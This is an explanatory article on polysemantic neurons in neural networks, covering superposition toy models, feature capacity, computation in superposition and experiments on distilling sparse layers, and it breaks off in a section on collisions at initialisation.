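# Polysemantic neurons and the architectural changes that reduce them

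## What polysemantic neurons are

An artificial neural network is made up of many simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. A polysemantic neuron is one whose output rises for several unrelated things, such as cats and cars in an image classifier, or city names and fragments of programming code in a language model. A neuron that responds to one thing is monosemantic. The difference matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. Neurons are the obvious parts to start from, but polysemantic neurons are a poor basis for an explanation because each one responds to several unrelated things.

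### Layers, neurons and features

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector $x$ and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP layer is two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them:

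$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}.$$

A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, given by $h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, where $w_i$ is a row of $W_{\text{in}}$. One can think of $w_i$ as a template. The better $x$ matches it, the more strongly the neuron fires.

The function $\sigma$ is the activation function. Without it, the two matrices would reduce to one and the layer could compute only a linear map. ReLU, the simplest common choice, is $\max(0, z)$. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an activation function meant to reduce mixing, approximates GeLU as $z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7z)$. Many recent language models instead use a gated variant, $h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$, in which the layer applies two matrices to the same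 input and multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate. A neuron is then one coordinate of $h$.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The term is hard to define exactly, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three definitions. The first counts any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. The paper settles on the third, which counts properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

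They also assume, with much of the field, that features are directions. The activation vector is then roughly a sum,

$$h \approx f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present and $v_i$ is its direction. A feature has a neuron to itself when its direction lies along one coordinate axis and no other feature uses that axis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method that revealed it. The method starts from random noise and uses gradients to adjust the image step by step until the chosen neuron fires strongly. A single picture can mislead, so the method also produces several at once, optimising them to differ from each other as well as to activate the neuron. For unit 55, the pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah,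 Cammarata and colleagues described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be tracking something they share, such as sleekness. AISafety.info, an educational site, points out that pictures that excite such a neuron should then also include snakes and ferrets, and they don't. The optimised images contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle blend of them. In the *Softmax Linear Units* paper, Elhage and colleagues grant that nobody can totally rule out some deep commonality, but they find the grouping of unrelated features a simpler explanation. Still, a neuron that looks incoherent may only be unfamiliar. High-low frequency detectors, which fire where fine detail on one side of an image region meets smooth texture on the other, at first confused Olah and colleagues, but turned out to have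 a single function, helping to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds.

Interpretations of other neurons have held up under much closer study. Curve detectors, in an earlier layer of InceptionV1, each fire for curved lines at a particular angle, and Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for this interpretation. Images optimised to excite the detectors contain curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. Artificial drawings of curves also excite them. Rotating a photograph shifts the firing from one detector to the next. The incoming weights form a readable curve-finding algorithm, and later neurons that use the detectors' output respond to things like circles and spirals. Weights set by hand on the same plan behave much like the learned ones. *Curve Circuits* (2021) carries out that reconstruction and finds that the hand-built neurons approximate the learned ones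 across a range of radii and orientations.

A neuron's second meaning would be easiest to miss among its weak activations, which few people examine. For *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata took over 800 images from across one neuron's whole range of activation and, without seeing the activations, sorted them by hand as curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve or unrelated. The labels separated cleanly by activation level. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The paper attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look at many of the "unrelated" images did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. These results rule out a common second trigger, though a rare one remains possible.

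### Related cases and unrelated ones

A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic if those inputs are related. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the images in a class into clusters and optimised a separate picture from each cluster. For the "grocery store" neuron, this produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park, which look different but all show a grocery store. They call such neurons multifaceted. InceptionV1 also has a neuron for balls of many kinds, and one for dog heads facing either way, because earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads separately and a later layer combines them. Olah and colleagues treat polysemantic neurons as the special case of multifaceted neurons in which the facets are unrelated.

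Whether concepts count as "unrelated" is a matter of judgement and depends on how finely they are divided. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that fires for cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the relevant category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers a stricter definition, which requires that there be two distinct concepts, that the neuron be highly active on inputs for each, and that intervening on those activations change the model's behaviour with respect to both. The causal requirement is an improvement because it excludes a neuron that merely correlates with a concept the model never uses it for. But "distinct" is weaker than "unrelated", and read literally, the definition would count the ball neuron as polysemantic, because golf balls and footballs are distinct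 concepts.

A neuron that fires for both the river and money senses of "bank" may simply detect the word, even though it looks polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such neurons encode word form and should not count as evidence that a model has packed several concepts together. The study identified word-form detectors without using sense labels, and these overlapped by 67 per cent with the neurons that fire regardless of sense. Disabling the latter had minimal effect on how the model processed word senses.

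### Privileged bases

Why expect a single coordinate to mean anything at all? In part of a transformer there is no reason to. The vector $x$ that passes between layers is the residual stream, a running sum: each layer reads it through a linear map and adds its own output to it. Suppose someone multiplies everything written into the stream by an invertible matrix $M$, and every matrix that reads from it by $M^{-1}$. Since

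$$(W_{\text{in}}M^{-1})(Mx) = W_{\text{in}}\,x,$$

every layer receives what it received before, and the model (normalisation steps aside) gives the same outputs. Yet all the coordinates of the stream have changed. The seventeenth coordinate has no better claim to a meaning than any other direction, and whoever wants meaningful directions has to go looking for them.

The same trick fails inside the MLP layer because an activation function sits between the two matrices. It would work only if $\sigma(Mz) = M\sigma(z)$, and for ReLU that holds only when $M$ reorders the neurons and rescales them by positive numbers. Mixing neurons breaks the equality. For example, adding 1 and −1 and then applying ReLU gives 0, while applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1. The architecture thus singles out one set of axes, called a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*,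 reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this sort.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, but does not guarantee it. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that activation functions only somewhat concentrate meaning in single neurons. It cites an example that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50, where neuron 1929 is highly active for both lipstick and wild boars.

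### Polysemanticity without superposition

The usual explanation for neurons like these is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This can be beneficial when few features are present at once. People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, but polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

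Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, separate them with a layer of two neurons and two features. Put feature 1 on the first axis and feature 2 on the second, so that $h = (f_1, f_2)$ and each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \quad v_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1), \quad h = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(f_1 - f_2,\; f_1 + f_2).$$

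Both neurons now respond to both features. (The first responds to them with opposite signs, so a ReLU layer, which cannot output negative numbers, would need a constant offset to represent these values.) But the directions are still at right angles, $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0$, and projecting $h$ onto $v_1$ recovers $f_1$ exactly, so the rotation has lost no information. Both neurons are therefore polysemantic by any definition based on individual neurons, even though the layer contains no superposition.

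If three features share the same two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, any two directions have an inner product of $-\tfrac12$. Projecting onto $v_1$ then gives $f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3$, where the last two terms are interference from the other features. Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their inner products, so the choice of axes can't create or remove superposition.

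If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must represent more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons don't prove that features outnumber neurons, because they also appear when the feature directions are rotated away from the neurons. The difference matters in practice because the right rotation makes a rotated code readable, but no rotation can give each feature its own neuron in superposition, where features outnumber neurons.

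### Why mixing obstructs reverse engineering

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues compare a network's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. To understand a weight, you have to know what the neurons at either end represent, just as you have to know what the variables in a line of code stand for. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. Researchers avoided this problem in small attention-only transformers by rewriting the model so that its description no longer included intermediate activations, but the nonlinearity in an MLP layer makes that impossible.

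### From connectionism to language models

Units with many meanings began as a proposal. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, argued against giving each concept its own unit and for schemes in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. One of their networks maps spellings to meanings through "word-set" units, each of which switches on for a whole set of words and supports every element of meaning that occurs in any of them. An element becomes active only if all the active word-set units support it. With $u$ such units active, $w$ words in each set, and a proportion $p$ of words sharing any given element, a wrong element slips through with probability

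$$\left(1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u}.$$

For $u = 5$ and $w = 10$ this is about 0.49 when $p = 0.2$, and about five in a million when $p = 0.01$. So the scheme works if elements of meaning are rare. In a small simulation with 20 words and 20 word-set units, the trained network produced the correct meaning 99.9 per cent of the time, and removing one unit typically made several words slightly less reliable instead of deleting a single word.

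Polysemantic neurons appear in modern networks without anyone designing them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units in classifiers of handwritten digits and photographs, then did the same for random combinations of units. Both sets of images looked equally coherent, so they concluded that meaning resides in the space of activations as a whole. However, they judged only the top few images, by eye, and a more systematic test found a difference. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well the regions where a unit fires match labelled concepts in the image, before and after a random rotation of the layer. The rotation significantly reduced interpretability, so individual neurons are more interpretable than random directions. The experience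 reported in *Feature Visualization* is consistent with both results, since random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

Meanwhile, researchers were finding more neurons that respond to unrelated things. In the supplement to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the image optimised to activate one hidden unit is a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever image the optimisation starts from. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described such neurons as polysemantic and traced one case through the weights of InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah's team named this superposition.

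Language models proved harder to interpret than vision models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models seem to match a clean feature only rarely. In their companion paper on softmax linear units, they say that despite significant effort, they had made very little progress in understanding even the first MLP layer of any standard model.

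## Mixing when features outnumber neurons

According to the superposition explanation, neurons are polysemantic because the network has more features than dimensions, so features share dimensions. Whether sharing helps depends on how often features are active together, how much each one matters, and how the network recovers them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough that much of this can be worked out on paper.

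### The toy model

The inputs are synthetic, so the experimenter knows their features, which nobody does for a real language model. Each input is a list of $n$ feature values $f_1, \dots, f_n$. A feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a small $p$ means sparse features. This sparsity is meant to mimic real data, where most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Features also differ in importance. For example, a floppy-ear detector helps a classifier that distinguishes dog breeds a lot, while another feature may barely affect the loss.

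The network squeezes the $n$ values into $m < n$ numbers and then tries to get them back:

$$h = Wf = f_1 v_1 + \dots + f_n v_n, \qquad \hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is $v_i$, the direction of feature $i$. To read that feature, the network projects $h$ onto $v_i$, adds a bias $b_i$ and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average over inputs of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2,$$

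where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. A feature with $v_i = 0$ has been dropped. The coordinates of $h$ are not yet neurons, because no activation function acts on them and one could rotate them freely. At this stage the model is only about storage.

### Two features on one line

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Put feature 1 at $+1$ and feature 2 at $-1$, with no bias, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$ and the network reads back $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Shi and colleagues work this through for features that are simply on or off, each on with probability $p$ independently of the other. At $p = 0.01$ it looks like this, with the best linear guess at feature 1 in the last column for comparison:

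| Features on | Probability | $h$ | ReLU reads $(f_1, f_2)$ | Best linear guess at $f_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9801 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| only 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.51 |
| only 2 | 0.0099 | −1 | (0, 1) | −0.49 |
| both | 0.0001 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.01 |

The ReLU read-out fails only in the last row, where the two features cancel and the network reads both as off. This happens on one input in 10,000, so the network misses feature 1 on one in a hundred of the inputs where it is on. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to feature 1 and always read feature 2 as off, which is wrong on one input in a hundred. The expected squared error is $p = 0.01$ for the dedicated dimension and $2p^2 = 0.0002$ for the shared one, a fiftieth as large. Sharing has the lower expected error whenever $p < \tfrac12$.

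When features take graded values, a collision loses only part of the information. If $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.3$, then $h = 0.5$, so the network understates the first feature and misses the second.

Without the ReLU, the same code is far less useful. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $\text{Var}(f_1)$, and $h$ has twice that variance, so the squared correlation is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f_1)^2}{\text{Var}(f_1)\cdot 2\,\text{Var}(f_1)} = \frac12 .$$

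A linear decoder therefore accounts for at most half the variance of each feature, however sparse the features are. The ReLU decoder accounts for $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or about 99 per cent at $p = 0.01$. As the table shows, a linear rule that raises its estimate of feature 1 when $h = 1$ has to lower it when $h = -1$, so every appearance of feature 2 pushes that estimate below zero. Shi and colleagues warn that a linear probe (a linear map fitted to predict some feature from a network's activations) can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

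### Sparsity and importance

For a network with no ReLU at all, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks to get

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|v_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)^2 .$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. With both importances equal to 1, the $+1/-1$ pair adds 0 to the first sum and 2 to the second, while dropping one feature gives a total loss of 1, so the linear network does better to drop one. In general, a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

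Adding the ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs where a single feature is active at full strength, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|v_i\|^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(v_i \cdot v_j + b_j)^2 .$$

An inner product of $-1$ now causes no error, because the ReLU sets the negative interference to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it understates the features that are present. The three directions 120 degrees apart described earlier, whose inner products are all $-\tfrac12$, therefore allow perfect recovery of three features from two dimensions, provided only one feature is active at a time. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

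Sparsity determines how often features are active together and interfere. If each of $n$ features is active independently with probability $p$, a given set of $k$ features is active with all others inactive with probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. As $p$ falls, inputs with one active feature therefore dominate the error, and interference between active features contributes less. High dimensions also help, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

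Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored the top four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a larger version, with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features started sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones shared only when the features were very sparse.

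The switch between these outcomes is abrupt. For two features in one dimension, the team varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. The trained networks fell into distinct regions in which they ignored the second feature, shared the dimension between both, or used it only for the second. For on/off features, one can calculate the borders by hand. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$, the loss is $pI$ from dropping the second, $p$ from dropping the first, and $p^2(1+I)$ from sharing. Sharing gives the lowest loss when $p$ is below both $I/(1+I)$ and $1/(1+I)$. Two equally important features should therefore share the dimension up to $p = 0.5$, but if one is ten times as important as the other, they should share it only up to about $p = 0.09$.

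This comparison covers only the obvious candidates. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, published alongside the original paper, that shows another regime for the version without biases. When both features are dense and important, both weights can settle near $1/\sqrt2$ with the same sign, and the network then reconstructs each feature as the average of the two.

Sharing can be limited even when all features are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies this case and distinguishes three regimes, using an effective count of represented features based on the lengths of their vectors. If the count is no larger than the width $m$, the features can all be perpendicular. If it lies between $m$ and $n$, features overlap and the network still leaves some out. If it equals $n$, every feature is represented.

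Which features share a neuron also depends on how often they occur together in the data. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that never occurred together were the ones that interfered. This helps explain why a neuron might respond to both cats and cars, which seldom need to be distinguished in the same patch of an image. Correlations in the data may also lead different models to group the same features, so checking whether a second model groups them differently is not a reliable way to identify polysemantic neurons.

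### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call it capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^4}{\sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)^2},$$

where the sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and a dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. For the $+1/-1$ pair the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so each feature has capacity $\tfrac12$. Features in the 120-degree triangle have $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$ each, and those in a regular pentagon have $\tfrac25$. In all three arrangements the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is the most they can ever add up to.

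Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity earlier and called it "dimensionality". In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they saw the features' dimensionalities cluster at these fractions, and the average stayed at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. They suspect that the regular geometry is partly specific to the toy model. Capacity depends only on inner products, so it does not measure polysemanticity that comes from rotation alone.

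The main result of Scherlis and colleagues treats capacity as a budget. Each feature can receive between 0 and 1, the total is $m$, and more capacity never makes the loss worse. At the optimum, all features with a fractional share must have the same marginal benefit,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda,$$

since otherwise moving a sliver of capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature whose marginal benefit is still above $\lambda$ at $C_i = 1$ keeps a whole dimension. One whose benefit is below $\lambda$ even at $C_i = 0$ gets nothing. Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. If each additional bit of capacity were worth more than the last, it would always be better to finish one feature before starting the next.

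To see when returns diminish, they solve a network whose neurons square their inputs. The target is $y = \sum_i a_i x_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the network has to approximate it with fewer neurons than features. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (\|v_i\|^2 - a_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j}(v_i \cdot v_j)^2, \qquad k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4].$$

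Here $k$ is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and large for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally big. Sparse features have a high $k$, which increases the loss from missing a feature relative to the loss from interference. For $k \le 3$, the most important features get a dimension each and the rest get nothing. For $k > 3$, a feature gets a whole dimension if $a_i > \lambda$, nothing if $a_i < 2\lambda/(k-1)$, and a fraction of a dimension if $a_i$ is between these values.

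That band widens as features become sparser. For a feature that is active with probability $p$ and uniformly distributed around zero when active, $k = 9/(5p)$. At $p = 0.6$, $k$ is exactly 3 and sharing disappears. At $p = 0.01$, $k$ is 180, and a feature about ninety times less important than the cut-off for a dedicated dimension still gets some capacity. If the features of natural language are anything like this sparse, most of them probably share dimensions.

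How features share neurons depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues' network often arranges features in small groups that do not interfere with one another, such as pairs that each occupy a separate line, so each neuron would carry only a few features in a well-chosen basis. In the squaring network, all the features that share neurons form one large block, and each neuron mixes many of them under any rotation of the axes. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest that changing the architecture, like changing the activation function, might be a way to control how polysemantic neurons are.

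### From storage to computation

Neurons in an MLP layer also compute, which the ReLU autoencoder above doesn't model. Elhage and colleagues first added an activation function to the hidden layer, $h = \text{ReLU}(Wf)$, so that its coordinates became neurons. They trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons at each sparsity level and kept the best. Networks trained on dense features had neurons dedicated to one feature each, those trained on sparser features had polysemantic neurons, and some networks had both kinds. But copying the input doesn't require the hidden ReLU. When the network had a bias, training shifted its neurons into the positive range, where a ReLU is linear.

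"Toy Models of Superposition" then changed the task to computing absolute values, which does need the nonlinearity. The obvious circuit, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover 20 features. The networks had 40 neurons and were trained on 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When they were sparse enough, the networks computed usable absolute values for more features than they had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons serving the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some of the others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron would appear monosemantic to anyone who examined only its strongest activations, as many neurons in real language models do.

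Part of the mechanism uses unequal weights to concentrate nearly all of the interference in one place, where the network can remove it. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight $-\tfrac12$, and writes to their outputs with weights $\tfrac12$ and 2. If B is $-1$, the neuron's value is $\tfrac12$, which gives the correct 1 for B and a small error of $\tfrac14$ for A. If A is 1, the value is 2, which gives the correct 1 for A but a spurious 4 for B. A second neuron strongly inhibits B's output whenever A is positive, which makes the error negative, and the ReLU on the output removes it.

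Computing with shared neurons is harder than storing features in shared dimensions. Shi and colleagues review the theory for on/off features with few active at once. The number of these features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width $m$. For computation, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit considered networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any selection of ANDs from a certain family (such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both on"). They proved that the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as $m^2/\log m$, which is still much larger than $m$.

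A construction by Hänni and colleagues computes ANDs of pairs of features using random connections. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the features and has a bias of $-1$, so it fires only if at least two of its features are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both feature 3 and feature 8 shows approximately whether both are on. Other active features set off some of those neurons, but the error is small if few features are on at once. Each AND is spread over many neurons, which also contribute to many other ANDs. However, the guarantee is asymptotic, and for a million features its leading factor alone is about 25 billion. Suitable random layers also make all pairwise ANDs readable, so finding an AND in a real model with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

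### Do trained networks compute this way?

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A naive solution gives 50 of the inputs one neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than the naive solution, and it looked like a clear example of computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to mixing between inputs in the training labels. The network had a connection that carried the inputs past the neurons along random directions that were not quite perpendicular. They showed that this was equivalent to training an ordinary one-layer network on the target $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ adds a little of each input to the labels of the others. With $M = 0$ the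 advantage disappeared. It grew with the size of $M$ up to a point, and a network trained with mixing returned immediately to the naive loss when fine-tuned without it. The last result matters most because it rules out the possibility that mixing only helped training find a good solution. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs, and the full mechanism remains unexplained.

Heimersheim, the senior author of that study, then helped find a version that does work. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the extra connection and changed the loss. Under squared error, the network still learned half the features and ignored the other half. Under the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. This is plausible because the fourth power penalizes ignoring features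 more heavily, relative to getting all of them slightly wrong. When errors are squared, an error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.5 on four features. When they are raised to the fourth power, it adds as much as errors of 0.5 on sixteen. Every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

The network learns an interpretable solution in which each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. To test whether these sets identify features, the researchers moved the activation values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. For every pair of features with sets of equal size, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The best solutions without superposition had at least 26 times the loss of this one. The network's outputs are also systematically too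 low, which limits how much an active feature affects the outputs for inactive ones.

This shows that training can produce computation in superposition and that the loss function helps determine whether it does. The absolute-value networks mixed features even with squared error. This may be because they had a bias and a ReLU on their outputs, which remove negative interference, while the 50-neuron network had neither. Language models minimise a different loss, next-token cross-entropy, and have further layers that could correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites experiments in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed large language models and found evidence of error correction specific to individual features. Theoretical constructions need some such correction to stop interference from building up over many layers, so the finding gives the superposition account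 some indirect support.

### Compressing a sparse layer

Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are, in effect, noisy compressions of much larger and sparser ones. This is hard to test because the larger network is hypothetical. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained such a network, a five-layer language model for children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, at most eight of which are active on any token, and the neurons mostly respond to one recognisable thing.

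Korznikov and colleagues took the middle MLP layer as a teacher and trained a student layer to reproduce its outputs from the same inputs. The student had 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active. It reached a normalised squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be perfect. To match up the two layers, they measured how active each student neuron $s_j$ is, on average, when a given teacher neuron $t_i$ is active, and scaled the results to sum to one.

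About 20 student neurons account for 80 per cent of this total for a typical teacher neuron, while a typical student neuron gets 80 per cent of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. For example, the four teacher neurons that contribute most to student neuron 310 promote parts of the body after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

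The two counts are not independent evidence, because if 8,192 teacher neurons each spread over 20 of 1,024 student neurons, the average student neuron must help represent about 160 teacher neurons. The student could have spread each teacher neuron over the whole layer, but it did not.

The weights provide a more demanding test. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the teacher neurons, weighting each by its share $b(t_i \mid s_j)$ in the student neuron's activity:

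$$\hat w_j = \sum_i b(t_i \mid s_j)\, w_i .$$

They then compared this average with the student's actual weights. The cosine similarity was around 0.60 for both input and output weights, against about 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of those of the features it encodes. Taken literally, this would be true of any neuron here, because 8,192 teacher vectors are more than enough to build any vector with 256 entries. The result is still informative because the proportions come from activity alone and predict the direction of the weights far better than chance. But the prediction is far from complete, since a cosine of 0.60 means that the predicted direction accounts for 36 per cent of the squared length of the real vector.

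A third finding is that teacher neurons that often fire together map to more similar sets of student neurons than those that rarely do, whereas the toy networks kept co-occurring features apart when possible. This difference may be an artifact of the measure. If two teacher neurons usually fire on the same tokens, averaging the student's activity over each one's tokens will give similar results, even if separate student neurons encode them. The same problem affects the figure of 150, because up to seven other teacher neurons are active whenever the one under study is. Switching off teacher neurons one at a time and retraining, or tracing each one's effect through the weights, would give a more reliable count.

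The experiment shows that forcing a mostly monosemantic layer into an eighth as many neurons produces polysemantic ones, on natural language and with features that no experimenter specified. Unlike a network in ordinary training, the student only imitated one layer of a small model and never had to predict text. It also had to reproduce a fixed list of 8,192 functions, whereas a network trained from scratch can leave features out or settle on different ones. The result doesn't show that mixing requires a shortage of neurons. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature, so a dense student with as many neurons as its teacher would be a useful control. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model is due to each cause.

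## Mixing when neurons are plentiful

A layer with at least as many neurons as features can give each feature its own neuron, but training does not always produce that arrangement. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, starts from random weights. Many arrangements can have the same low loss, including some that mix unrelated features in one neuron.

### Collisions at initialisation

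In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) describe one way this happens, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Before training, each neuron's random weights match some features slightly better than others. If one neuron happens to be the best match for both dogs and aeroplanes, training may strengthen both matches until the neuron represents both, even though other neurons are free.

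Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works out the dynamics in a variant of the toy autoencoder from the superposition experiments. It has $n$ features, $m \ge n$ neurons, no biases, and a ReLU on the output only. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. As before, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and its entry $v_{ik}$ is the feature's weight on neuron $k$. The loss is

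$$L = \sum_i \Bigl[(1-\|v_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{ReLU}(v_i\cdot v_j)^2 + \lambda\|v_i\|_1\Bigr].$$

The first two terms are the losses from missing features and from interference, as before. The third is an L1 penalty, a small constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activations, which favours having few active neurons. It also gives the layer a privileged basis. Without one, every neuron would carry some weight for every feature.

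Early in training the overlaps are small, so one can follow a single feature on its own. Up to constant factors, its weight on neuron $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d|v_{ik}|}{dt} = (1-\|v_i\|^2)\,|v_{ik}| - \lambda .$$

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the penalty subtracts the same amount from every weight. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\|v_i\|^2)$ therefore grow, and the rest shrink to zero. Because the length of $v_i$ changes slowly, the threshold stays close to $\|v_i\|^2/\|v_i\|_1$. For a feature with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, that is $0.98/1.6 \approx 0.61$, so only the first weight grows. With many neurons, the threshold rises as the weakest weights reach zero, until only one neuron has a nonzero weight, usually the one that started with the largest.

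Two features collide if they start with their largest weights on the same neuron. By symmetry the probability of this is $1/m$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

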